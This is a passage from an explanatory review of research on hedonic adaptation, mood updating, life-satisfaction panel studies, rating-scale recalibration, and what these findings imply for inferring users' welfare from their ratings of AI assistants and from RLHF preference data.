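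The result is easy to explain for the quiz and the puzzles, where the researchers had only rough estimates of what people expected, but harder to explain for the gambles, where the odds were on the screen. Carrillo and colleagues have no strong explanation. They suggest that their sample may have been too small, or that an unrelated choice between the result and the mood rating weakened the connection. They also asked for a rating in every round, which may have focused people on the latest result. If details like these can remove the effect of expectations, the effect may not carry over reliably to people rating a chatbot between other tasks.

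Behind these comparisons is a larger disagreement about what mood is for. Both sides can use the same updating rule:

new mood = old mood + η·(x − old mood)

The number η sets how quickly mood changes, but researchers disagree about what x is. In *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (2016), mood depends on the cumulative impact of unexpected outcomes, so x is a prediction error. A good mood then means that things are getting better, which could be useful because improvements often come together. For example, ripe fruit on one tree suggests ripe fruit on the next. Carrillo and colleagues describe an alternative from their own group, in which x is the reward minus the effort it took. Mood then settles at the average return on a person's efforts, so a good mood means that things are going well.

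Suppose an assistant improves from 3 to 5 and stays there. If mood tracks momentum, the user's mood rises, then returns to its earlier level once she expects a 5. If mood tracks the average, it rises and stays up. The feedback-only result from 2026 fits the second account better, but the sessions ran a couple of hours at most, so they can't show whether the improvement in mood would last for months.

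### Beginnings, peaks and endings

The forgetting factor might also help explain the cold-water and colonoscopy results, in which the peak and the end of an episode outweighed its length. Suppose that someone's pain is 8 out of 10 for six periods, and that in a longer trial it then falls to 7, 6 and 5 over three more. Applying Rutledge and colleagues' average forgetting factor of 0.61 to these made-up numbers gives:

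| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain | 48 | 66 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6.5 |
| Pain still felt at the end, with forgetting | 19.5 | 15.7 |

The longer trial contains more pain but leaves the person feeling better when it stops. If she remembers how she felt at the end, she will prefer to repeat the longer trial, and we can explain her preference without a special rule about peaks. Rutledge and colleagues noted the similarity and said their equation gives peaks no extra weight because the outcomes in their task were all similar in size.

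The evidence for endings is also stronger than the evidence for peaks. The trial that prolonged some colonoscopies assigned the milder ending at random, so the difference in patients' ratings is hard to explain any other way. The correlation between later ratings and the average of peak and end is weaker evidence, because a procedure with one terrible moment was probably also worse on average, and the ratings may reflect that.

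Later work on mood has challenged the emphasis on recent events. In *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood*, Keren, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested a model in which a person expects the average of everything she has received so far. The first result enters every later average, so early results keep influencing her mood, although recent surprises also matter. When predicting people's next ratings, this model had a typical squared error about 4% lower than the standard model's when wins and losses came at random, 9% lower when they came in long runs, and 14% lower when the game adjusted itself to move each player's mood as far as possible.

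The advantage is small in the version closest to the original task. It also concerns mood during a game, whereas the cold-water volunteers judged an episode after it ended. But the peak–end rule gives the beginning no weight unless the peak falls there. If Keren and colleagues are right, a bad first answer could lower a user's ratings for the rest of the session, and a developer might wrongly blame the later answers.

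### Small stakes and short games

The smartphone game usually took three to five minutes, according to *Risk Taking for Potential Reward Decreases across the Lifespan* (2016), and had no lasting effect on players' lives. The laboratory versions lasted longer but paid only a few pounds or euros. Players knew the odds of every gamble and could always take a sure amount instead. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues point out that most decisions outside a laboratory are different. Nothing after the last round could have changed a player's mind in hindsight.

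The tasks also had little effect on some people's moods. Carrillo and colleagues excluded 17 of their 54 gamblers from the modelling because their ratings hardly varied. For the rest, the best model did better than a straight line through time in only 54% of cases. Mood tended to drift downwards during all three tasks, whatever the results, and other researchers have found the same drift. A developer comparing ratings from early and late in a session could mistake this drift for a decline in the quality of the answers.

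Even if a model fits momentary ratings well, the ratings may not be informative about how someone's life is going. In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024) gave a gambling task to two samples of 179 and 288 people, and the happiness equation explained more than half the variation in their ratings. People with lower baseline mood in the game had more symptoms of depression at the time, but their mood did not predict whether those symptoms would get worse over the next three weeks. The tone of what participants had written about their previous fortnight, in less than ten minutes, did predict this, though only modestly.

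## Long-term studies of adaptation to life changes

Gambling games end within hours, before anyone can get used to winning. To find out whether satisfaction fades while circumstances stay the same, researchers have to follow people for months or years after a change in their lives. These studies have undermined a theory many psychologists once accepted, that people always return to the same level of happiness.

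### The hedonic treadmill

In 1971, the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed the theory of the hedonic treadmill. They thought that feelings about good and bad events fade until the person is back at neutral, much as people soon stop noticing a smell. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) explain in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* that, under the theory, people keep trying to become happier because they wrongly believe that the next success will make them happier for good.

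In the best-known study, published in 1978, Brickman and two colleagues interviewed 22 people who had won a lottery in the previous year and a half, 29 people paralysed in accidents within the previous year, and a small comparison group. The winners were no happier than the comparison group, and the accident victims still rated themselves above the middle of the happiness scale. Many psychologists took the results to show that people adapt to almost anything.

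The actual figures are much less striking. Diener and colleagues calculated that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, a gap that most psychologists would call large. If happiness scores follow a bell curve, the average victim was less happy than about 77% of the comparison group. The study included only 22 winners, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate gain in happiness from winning.

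Brickman and his colleagues interviewed people only once, so they did not know how happy anyone had been beforehand. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) point out in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* that outgoing people may be more likely to do the things that cause spinal injuries. If so, the victims may have started out happier than average and lost more happiness than the comparison shows. The victims did recall a happier past than other people did, but nostalgia could explain that.

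In 1982 the psychologist Roxane Silver followed people with spinal injuries, though for only about two months. A week after their accidents they reported strong negative emotions, but by the end of the study happiness was their strongest emotion. Later reviews found that people with such injuries are less happy than the general population, by a moderate to large margin. These findings are compatible, because a person can be happy more often than not and still be much less happy than before the injury.

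Diener and colleagues kept the idea of a set point, the level to which a person's happiness tends to return, but revised most of what the treadmill theory said about it. Most people's set points are well above neutral, and they differ between people, partly for genetic reasons. Mood and life satisfaction can move in different directions, so one person may have several set points. Set points can also shift. Among Germans who rated their life satisfaction over 17 years, 24% changed significantly between the first five years and the last five, and 9% changed by about two standard deviations or more.

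### Marriage, bereavement, unemployment and disability

Panel surveys collect answers from the same people year after year, so they record satisfaction before and after an event. Clark and colleagues used twenty years of data from a German panel in which people rate how satisfied they are with their lives, all things considered, from 0 to 10. The data included 2,107 marriages, 2,106 people becoming unemployed and 500 people losing a husband or wife. The researchers compared each person's ratings at different times, allowing for changes in things like age, health and income. The table shows how many points they estimated each event added or took away.

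| | Year before | First year | Second year | Third year | After five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, men | −0.27 | −0.76 | −0.78 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
| Unemployment, women | −0.23 | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.15 |
| Marriage, men | +0.32 | +0.31 | +0.12 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Marriage, women | +0.20 | +0.39 | +0.18 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Widowhood, men | −0.14 | −1.02 | −0.21 | −0.27 | +0.31 |
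| Widowhood, women | −0.53 | −1.02 | −0.32 | 0.00 | +0.32 |
| New child, men | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.06 |
| New child, women | +0.20 | +0.18 | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

The increase in satisfaction from marriage is gone by the third year, even though these figures cover only people who stay married. Losing a spouse lowers satisfaction more than any other event in the table, but most of the effect fades within two years.

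Unemployment is different, because men in their fifth year without a job were no more satisfied than men in their first. These figures describe people who are still out of work, and they understate the harm because they compare unemployed people with people outside the labour force. Compared with having a job, the first year of unemployment lowers men's satisfaction by about a full point. Women seem to recover somewhat after four years, but the estimate for five years or more is based on just 33 observations. According to Diener and colleagues, some of the loss persists even after people find work again.

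A new child first raises women's satisfaction and then lowers it below its earlier level. Adaptation alone would not do that, since it only brings satisfaction back towards that level. Circumstances also change after the event. Caring for a two-year-old differs from caring for a newborn, and married life and widowhood also change from year to year. Panel studies therefore measure adaptation together with the effects of these other changes.

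People also react before an event happens. Men were 0.49 points below their usual satisfaction in the year before a divorce but only 0.07 points below it in the year after. Their satisfaction had been low for up to four years before the divorce, so someone who compared only the year before with the year after would wrongly conclude that divorce had made men about 0.4 points happier. A developer who measured users' satisfaction just before a widely advertised launch could make the same mistake, because users might already be pleased about the new product or impatient with the old one.

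Researchers using the same German panel disagree about how fast people adapt. Clark and colleagues found complete adaptation to both widowhood and divorce. Earlier analyses by Richard Lucas, one of Clark's co-authors, suggested that widows had nearly recovered after about eight years and that divorce had lasting effects. In a 2006 draft of their paper, Clark and colleagues called adaptation to marriage incomplete, but in the published version they could not rule out that it was complete. Failing to rule out complete adaptation is weaker evidence than showing that the effect is zero, especially for widowhood among men, where they had only 123 cases.

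A yearly interview can take place anywhere from a few days to nearly twelve months after an event, which is one reason adaptation is hard to measure. *Zooming in on Life Events* (2012) compared dating events to within three months with dating them to within a year, and found that the more precise dates showed adaptation more clearly, particularly after bad events.

Average satisfaction can also return to its starting point when many people's satisfaction has not. After marriage, some people stay above their old level for years and others stay below it. Diener and colleagues report that these changes varied across people almost as much as their initial satisfaction did. People who were less satisfied before marrying tended to gain more from it in the long run, perhaps because more satisfied people already had plenty of support. Mancini, Bonanno and Clark (2011) likewise found that people follow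 different paths after the same event. If an AI assistant's average rating returned to its old level, some users might still be benefiting while others were worse off than before.

Lucas studied disability using two national panels, one German and one British. In one, he followed 679 people for an average of about seven years before they became disabled and seven years after. In the other, he followed 272 people for about three and a half years before and five years after. Their life satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount and showed very little recovery. People with a certified disability of 100% ended up 1.20 standard deviations below their own earlier level. However, the economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee analysed one of the same panels with a different statistical model and found considerable adaptation. How much people adapt to disability is still in dispute, and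 estimates depend partly on the model used.

### Housing and money

People who marry or lose their jobs differ from people who don't, and panel studies can only partly correct for this. A lottery removes the problem because chance alone decides who gets the benefit.

Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, studied a charity that provides simple prefabricated houses to very poor families in Latin American slums. Each house costs less than $1,000, and the family pays a tenth of this. The charity couldn't build enough houses for everyone, so it drew lots among 2,373 eligible households in 74 settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. The researchers surveyed the households before building began and once afterwards. The second survey took place on average 16 months after families received their houses in some settlements, and 24 months after in others.

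After 16 months, the share of people who were satisfied with their quality of life was about 40% higher among families offered a house than among those who weren't. After 24 months, the gain was 60% smaller. Satisfaction with the floor, walls, roof and protection from rain rose by 54% to 97% at first, and those gains were 41% to 55% smaller in the settlements that had had the houses longer. Yet the houses were in equally good condition in both groups of settlements, and the families' incomes had not fallen. This closely resembles the example of the improved assistant, whose ratings fall although its quality stays the same.

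The evidence that the effect faded is weaker than the evidence that the houses helped. The researchers never surveyed the same family twice after the move, so they had to infer the decline by comparing different settlements. Houses were assigned to families at random, but the order in which settlements received them was not random, though the two groups of settlements looked alike before building began. In El Salvador, answers to the question about quality of life were also missing for 43% of the families who hadn't been offered a house. To be cautious, the researchers filled in 84 of those answers as "satisfied".

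Without the filled-in answers, the gain was 26 percentage points after 16 months and about 10 points after 24. The adaptation-level formula, in which a fixed fraction of the feeling disappears in each period, does not fit these numbers. It implies that the gain was more than 190 percentage points when the families moved in, which is impossible, and the implied figure is even higher if part of the gain is permanent. Unless sampling error has badly distorted the estimates, either satisfaction held up for a year or so and then dropped, or the settlements differed in some way besides the time elapsed.

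In other housing studies, the gains faded more slowly, or faded in one measure and not another. Galiani and colleagues cite a German study in which people who had moved to a better home were still more satisfied with their housing five years later, but no more satisfied with their lives. They also cite Moving to Opportunity, a randomised American programme in which adults who had moved to less poor neighbourhoods reported greater well-being 10 to 15 years after the programme began.

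In a study published in 2020, the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini repeated Brickman's lottery comparison on a far larger scale. In 2016 they surveyed 3,334 people who had played either of two Swedish lotteries. Just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor, between 5 and 22 years earlier. The Swedish Institute for Social Research describes the study in *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*.

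The big winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, and still were more than ten years after the win. They were much happier with their finances, but no more satisfied with their health or relationships. Most had kept a good part of the money, and many had cut their working hours. They also rated themselves as slightly happier, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Nobody had measured their happiness just after they won, so we can't tell whether it had faded.

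Studies of ordinary income suggest the opposite. Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch followed people in Germany and found that they adapted completely to changes in income within four years. One reason may be that a higher salary raises a person's idea of a good salary. In 1971 Bernard van Praag found that people who had earned more in the past had a larger sum in mind when they called an income "good" or "sufficient". A lottery prize may do less to raise that standard, because people don't expect to win another. The German result could also reflect other changes in people's lives, since chance did not decide who got the higher incomes.

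Another possible reference point is what other people earn. Clark, Frijters and Shields proposed that people judge their wealth against that of a reference group, which would help explain why Americans' reported happiness did not rise with their incomes over several decades. On this view, a raise for everyone in an office would not make them more satisfied for long, and a raise for only one person would make the others less satisfied. Di Tella and colleagues suggested that people adapt to income itself but not to their position relative to others.

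Galiani and colleagues tested this indirectly. Every family received the same kind of house, so the poorer families should have moved up further relative to their neighbours. If rising above others gives lasting satisfaction, the poorer families' gains should have faded less, but they faded at the same pace as those of the better-off families. This counts against relative position as the explanation for the fading in these slums, though the researchers did not directly measure whom the families compared themselves with. The study also concerned people who were new to having a dry floor, and office workers comparing salaries may be more sensitive to rank.

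Cash payments to poor people have measurable psychological benefits, but it is less clear how long they last. In Mexico, researchers found lower rates of depression among mothers who received payments from the government's Oportunidades programme, and fewer symptoms of depression among poor people who received a non-contributory pension. Galiani and colleagues note that none of these studies examined whether the benefit changed over time. This gap matters because people come to expect regular payments. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a family that fully expected next month's transfer would feel no gain when it arrived, although it would still get whatever the money bought.

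### Mood and life satisfaction

The Swedish result raises the possibility that life satisfaction and mood adapt at different speeds. To examine this, Kettlewell, Ho and colleagues (2020) compared the effects of 18 life events on how people felt and on how they judged their lives in *The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing*. They used a panel of about 14,000 Australians. The interviews took place between 2002 and 2016 (UTS, 2020). Marriage, childbirth and a large financial gain did the most good. Indiana Public Media (2021) reports that the benefits of good events generally wore off after two years and people generally recovered from bad ones after about four.

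Life satisfaction and mood differed most after the birth of a child. In the first year, parents were more satisfied with their lives but less happy, according to Inquirer Technology's *Major life events have the biggest effect on well-being, says study*. Marriage and retirement also raised life satisfaction without improving mood. Whether an AI system rated having a baby as good or bad for parents would therefore depend on which measure it learned from.

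*Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann et al., 2012) combined longitudinal results from 188 publications and 65,911 people, covering four family events and four work events. Buecker (2023) cites it as evidence that major life events tend to affect life satisfaction for longer than they affect mood.

Lindqvist suggests that this is because people who say how happy they are mostly report their current mood, whereas people who say how satisfied they are consider whether they have what they can reasonably ask of life. A lottery winner who thinks about her life will remember that she has no mortgage, but this doesn't lift her mood every day. If he is right, the fading depends partly on whether the question brings the benefit to mind. A thumbs up is closer to a report of mood, so it may miss lasting benefits that a yearly survey would pick up.

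### Why one correction factor is not enough

The simplest way to correct for adaptation would be to multiply later effects on satisfaction by a fixed number. If the effect of a life change always fell by half between the first year and the third, a developer could double the third-year effect to recover the first-year one.

The German figures show that no single multiplier would correct for adaptation. To recover men's first-year reactions from their third-year reactions, the developer would have to multiply the effect of unemployment by 1.3 and the effect of marriage by 17. If he used 17 for both, he would conclude that losing a job lowers men's satisfaction by about ten points on a 0-to-10 scale. For women with a new child, no positive multiplier would work, because the effect changes sign between the first and third years. Even the 17 is close to meaningless, because the third-year effect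 of marriage is so small compared with its margin of error that it may be zero, in which case no multiplier could recover the first-year effect.

The same problem affects Gershman's formula, in which w is the share of a situation's value that people go on feeling. Judging by these studies, w is close to zero for marriage, well above zero for unemployment, and perhaps quite high for a large lottery prize. A system that learned from long-run satisfaction would therefore learn to help people find jobs but not partners.

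A developer could try to estimate a separate factor for each kind of benefit, but would also need different factors for different people and questions, since gains in mood and life satisfaction fade at different speeds. The developer would also have to know that ratings fell because of adaptation, rather than because the product got worse or people used the rating scale more strictly. Galiani and colleagues could rule out worse houses only because they had inspected housing quality separately from the families' opinions of it. A developer could similarly check whether the assistant's tax answers are still correct. This would show that the benefit remained, but not how much it mattered to the people who had stopped noticing it.

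## Whether feelings adapt or only the use of the rating scale

A man rates his life 7 out of 10. Two years later his kidneys have failed, he spends three afternoons a week on dialysis, and he again rates his life 7. He may feel as good as he did before, or he may feel worse and have changed what he means by a 7, because he now compares himself with the other patients instead of his healthy friends.

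Scale recalibration is a change in what a person means by a given number on a rating scale, separate from any change in the feeling itself. It can hide a real change in feeling or make a steady feeling look as if it has changed. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* describes a person who rated their chronic pain 7 out of 10, then rated the same pain 5 after the much worse pain of a kidney stone.

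We can't tell recalibration from adaptation by looking at average ratings. When users' ratings of an improved assistant fall, the users may still enjoy it as much as before but rate it more strictly.

People change how they use rating scales. *Are They Really That Happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which older adults rated their own health higher when the top of the scale meant perfect health for someone their age than when it meant perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the researchers wrote only "perfect health", people apparently took it to mean for someone their age. *Response shifting*, a review of interviews with patients, found signs of recalibration in 10 of 14 studies. Many patients compared themselves with people in poorer health or had lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. Researchers disagree about how much of the apparent adaptation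 these changes in scale use explain.

### Dialysis and colostomy patients

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week the device beeped at random moments, and each person rated what their mood had been just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected an average mood of −0.38.

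Asking people about the present moment avoids memory errors but doesn't prevent recalibration. A patient might call a moment "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues couldn't rule this out, though they doubted it. In related work, the gap between patients' and other people's ratings of an illness had grown rather than shrunk when the scale had clearly defined steps.

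Another of their findings fits either explanation. The patients guessed that their mood would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, which is higher than the healthy people's actual average of 0.83. Riis and colleagues concluded that patients don't realise how well they have adapted. But a patient who had come to give the same mood a higher rating would also rate a healthy life above 0.83.

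Researchers can check whether people's use of the scale has changed by asking them to rate a vignette, a description of a fictional person's life that stays the same each time. If a patient rates that life 5 before his illness and 7 afterwards, his use of the scale has probably shifted by two points.

Lacey and colleagues used a similar idea when they asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate the quality of life that goes with 25 conditions, from dandruff to quadriplegia. If patients only gave higher numbers, they would rate every condition higher and leave the order unchanged. Instead, they ranked quality of life with their own disease higher than other people did, and the researchers found no sign that they used the scale differently overall. This is good evidence that patients see their own disease as less bad than others do. It is weaker evidence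 about how patients feel, since a person might judge the disease by one standard and their own mood by another. *It must be awful for them* found that raters' own health affects how sharply they distinguish milder from more severe conditions, so scale use is not entirely independent of illness.

*Misremembering colostomies?* surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 patients who had had a colostomy, an operation that reroutes the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. 100 of the patients had since had the operation reversed. The main comparison used a time trade-off instead of a rating scale, so respondents said how much of their remaining life they would give up to spend the rest in good health. Current patients valued life with a colostomy much more highly than former patients did, and the former patients' answers were close to the public's.

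A change in how people use the rating scale can't easily explain that difference, because nobody was rating a feeling. The researchers suggest that the former patients relied on a theory of how a colostomy must affect someone's life, rather than remembering what theirs had been like. If so, people can badly misjudge their own past, which is a problem for the next method.

### Re-rating the past and the Easterlin paradox

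Researchers can also ask people to rate their past on the scale they use today. Suppose the dialysis patient now says his life before the illness was a 9. He called it a 7 at the time, so his scale has apparently moved by two points, and today's 7 would have been a 5 on his old scale.

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, apply this to the Easterlin paradox, which the economist Richard Easterlin described in 1974. At any one time, richer people and richer countries tend to report being happier, but over decades of economic growth a country's average hardly rises. (Some economists dispute the second half.) Prati and Senik write the two possible explanations as:

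Adaptation: rating = f(h(c, c̄))

Rescaling: rating = f(h(c), c̄)

Here c is a person's circumstances, c̄ the standard they have come to expect, h the feeling, and f the way they turn the feeling into a number. A rising standard reduces the feeling itself in the first equation but affects only the number in the second. Prati and Senik say that both explanations fit the same ratings and that no study has definitively separated them. They therefore work out how American happiness would have changed if the second explanation, rescaling, were correct.

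In 1959 Americans placed themselves, on average, at 6.58 on a ladder from the worst possible life (0) to the best possible life (10). In 1964 a new sample averaged 6.81 and rated their lives five years earlier at 5.92, which is 0.66 lower than the rating given in 1959. Prati and Senik attribute 0.12 of such a drop to a general tendency to remember the past as worse than it was. If the remaining 0.54 is a shift of the whole scale, 6.81 in 1964 corresponds to 7.35 on the 1959 ladder.

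They repeat this for each five-year period up to 2008. If the whole scale shifted, satisfaction roughly doubled. If the bottom stayed fixed and the top moved, it grew about 2.5 times, almost as fast as income per person. Under this second assumption, the average American in 2008 would stand at 17.2 on the 1959 ladder, whose top was 10.

These results depend heavily on memory. Prati and Senik estimated the memory bias at 0.12 by asking 1,647 Americans to recall how they had rated their lives two weeks earlier, and they assume that the bias is the same after five years. In support, they report that 557 British people recalled their income brackets with about the same average error after two years as after one. But remembering an income is not much like remembering a feeling. Judging by the survey averages, the drop is roughly 0.7 points every five years, so a memory bias of that size would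 remove nearly all the growth. Prati and Senik tried biases of up to 0.6 and still found some growth.

The same two economists had earlier treated people's errors about their past happiness as errors of memory. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, they analysed surveys of more than 60,000 adults in four countries and found that people generally overstated how much their lives had improved. Happy people recalled more improvement than there had been, and unhappy people recalled more decline.

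Easterlin's own explanation requires no rescaling. He thought that people asked about their past happiness remember their old circumstances, such as a smaller income, and judge them by their current standards. The colostomy study suggests that people do something like this.

Prati and Senik's correction gives more plausible results in some hard cases. Ukrainians reported about the same life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, before Russia's full-scale invasion, but the corrected figure fell. The birth of a child often appears to leave parents no better off, but it has a positive effect after the correction. However, a Ukrainian who reasons that life must have been better before the invasion would produce the same correction without remembering how they felt.

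### Comparing ratings with behaviour

Arbitrary ratings shouldn't predict what people do. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) tested this with surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia. It checked whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicted whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital by the next.

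In all three countries, the less satisfied people were, the more likely they were to leave, and the relationship was fairly close to a straight line. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted these events better than a set of facts about people's income, work, education and family. The pattern held when Kaiser and Oswald compared each person's ratings only with that person's own average, so it doesn't just reflect gloomy people moving more often.

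This is strong evidence that the ratings carry information and that a drop from 8 to 7 means something similar to a drop from 5 to 4, but it doesn't settle whether feelings adapt. The comparison of predictive power removed anything that changed for everyone between one survey year and the next, including any shared drift in how people use the scale. Quitting also depends on expectations, so a worker who has come to expect more may both rate her job lower and quit it, even though the job hasn't changed.

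Behaviour could still help with the narrower question of what a rating means. Suppose two groups of subscribers rate an assistant 3 out of 5, one in its first week and the other in its fourth month, and both have the same alternatives. If the second group cancels much less often, its members are probably rating more strictly. If both groups cancel at the same rate, a 3 probably still means the same thing. Even then, habit could keep the long-time subscribers from leaving.

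### Averages from ordered answers

Many surveys offer only ordered answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show that even if everyone uses the scale the same way, such answers almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average without further assumptions.

Their argument depends on the fact that a ranking doesn't fix the distances between people. In a hypothetical example, happiness x follows a bell curve in each of two groups of users. Group A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and group B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.3, so group A is happier on average. If we measure happiness as eˣ instead, everyone keeps the same place in the ranking and ticks the same box, so the survey data don't change. But the average of eˣ is e^(mean + variance/2), which is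 about 4.5 for group A and 5.2 for group B. Group B is now happier on average, because stretching the top of the scale gives more weight to its very happy members.

A reversal like this is always possible when the two bell curves have different spreads, though it sometimes requires stretching the bottom of the scale instead. Bond and Lang's companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, shows that none of nine well-known findings, including the Easterlin paradox and the effects of marriage, children and disability, follows from the order of the answers alone.

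The usual reply is that people don't space their answers in such extreme ways. Prati and Senik describe an experiment in which people matched ages to five labels from "young" to "old" and divided a lifetime into equal 15-year stretches. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* argues that people want others to understand their answers, so they read a scale in the most obvious way. A pilot survey of 128 people in the institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* tentatively supported roughly even spacing.

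According to *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), economists also found in 2004 that methods using only the order of the answers gave much the same results as methods treating the numbers as evenly spaced. This offers limited reassurance, because the methods using only order assume a particular shape for the distribution of happiness, which Bond and Lang question. Still, near-even spacing on a scale from 0 to 10 makes drastic reversals unlikely. A thumbs up or down offers much less protection because it has only two levels. The share of thumbs up can't show how widely users' feelings vary, let alone whether an update pleased many people slightly or a few people enormously.

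### What a learner can infer from ratings

All of this can go into one simple formula for a rating:

rating = W − r − k

W is the person's welfare, r is the reference point and k is how strictly she marks. The feeling is W − r, and k affects only the number she gives for it. An AI system that learns from ratings sees only the left-hand side. If a user's rating drops by 2 points between the first week and the fourth month, any of these changes would fit:

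| Explanation | Change in W | Change in r | Change in k | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant serves her less well | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| She has adapted | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| She marks more strictly | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| It serves her better, but both standards have risen | +1 | +2 | +1 | −2 |

More ratings don't help, because each new one may come with a new reference point and a new way of marking. For any series of ratings and any guess about her welfare, some path for r + k makes the two agree exactly. (A hedonist would count W − r as her welfare and would need to correct only for k. Theories on which a benefit still counts after the pleasure has faded require a correction for both.)

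Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, which many different pairs of reward function and planner could produce. For example, she could be perfectly rational and value what she pursues, value the opposite and always choose what serves her values least, or value nothing and follow a fixed rule.

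Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out these absurd ones, which are about as simple as any that fit because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. In the rating formula, r and k correspond to the planner.

A learner can start with assumptions about people. People work out what their friends want every day by assuming that others mostly pursue what they value and mostly value familiar things. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can solve the problem of inferring preferences, and deny only that a learner could get them from behaviour alone.

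To rank two answers, a learner need only assume that r and k stay constant while a person compares them. To judge whether she is better off than she was four months ago, it must also assume how fast her standards drift, and modest assumptions about drift can lead to very different conclusions. In Prati and Senik's data, Americans' satisfaction barely rose over half a century if the scale stayed the same, doubled if it shifted, and grew 2.5 times if it stretched.

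### Unstable raters in AI feedback data

People's standards may shift even from one rating to the next. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two existing datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of repeated ratings. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

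In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the overall rate of inconsistency was 36%, but this includes pairs of requests that differed in harmfulness. For pairs with the same meaning but different wording, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

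The claim that many such ratings don't reflect genuine preferences is an interpretation of these measurements. Ghafouri and colleagues took 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same exchange, and judged from the content that in 25 of them the person had no real preference. They reasoned that nobody has a settled view of a routine greeting. But a rater might also change her score for the greeting right after seeing a much better or worse reply, which would be ordinary reference dependence. The datasets don't record what raters expected, so they can't be used to distinguish reference dependence from the lack of a preference.

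Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent raters judged requests to be 13 points more harmful on average, and that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. They conclude that the less consistent raters are biased towards leniency and not just noisy. Part of the difference may arise because a person who rates nearly everything 100 will look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

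Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, discuss changes that many raters share. They suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper proposes a way to test this argument but contains no data from raters. They cite documented strain among content moderators, but say there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI answers.

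Their calculation does show why a shared change matters. If a fraction f of the choices come from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the chance of choosing answer A by δ, the overall chance rises by f·δ. With made-up values of 0.2 for f and 0.15 for δ, an even split between A and B becomes 53 to 47. The reward model then scores A about 0.12 higher than B. With a weak penalty for straying from the starting model (β = 0.1 in the earlier formula), training would more than triple the odds of giving A over B.

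Collecting more choices wouldn't remove the shift, and it may not add much precision either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters working in groups of 200 under the same conditions could provide only as much information as 48 independent raters, if judgements within each group are moderately correlated.

Users who get used to an assistant at the same time could cause a similar shift, with f close to 1. Stricter marking would cancel out in side-by-side choices, but higher expectations could still change which qualities users care about most. To detect either change, a developer would have to show the same people the same answers months apart and record what they had used in between. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's most direct test, whether raters' preferences drift with their exposure to distressing material, also requires records of individual raters that only the companies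 have.

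## Experiments on expectations and repeated use of AI

Researchers can test how much expectations affect ratings of AI by telling people different things about the same chatbot, or by giving them one chatbot for weeks and tracking their ratings. Results from the experiments on expectations differ even on the direction of the effect. In the longer experiments, some ratings fell, some held steady and some rose.

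### Overselling and underselling a model

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 Americans each work with one of six language models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each person first saw a page giving the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the participants. Another third were oversold, meaning the page described a better model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. The rest were undersold, meaning the page described a worse one.

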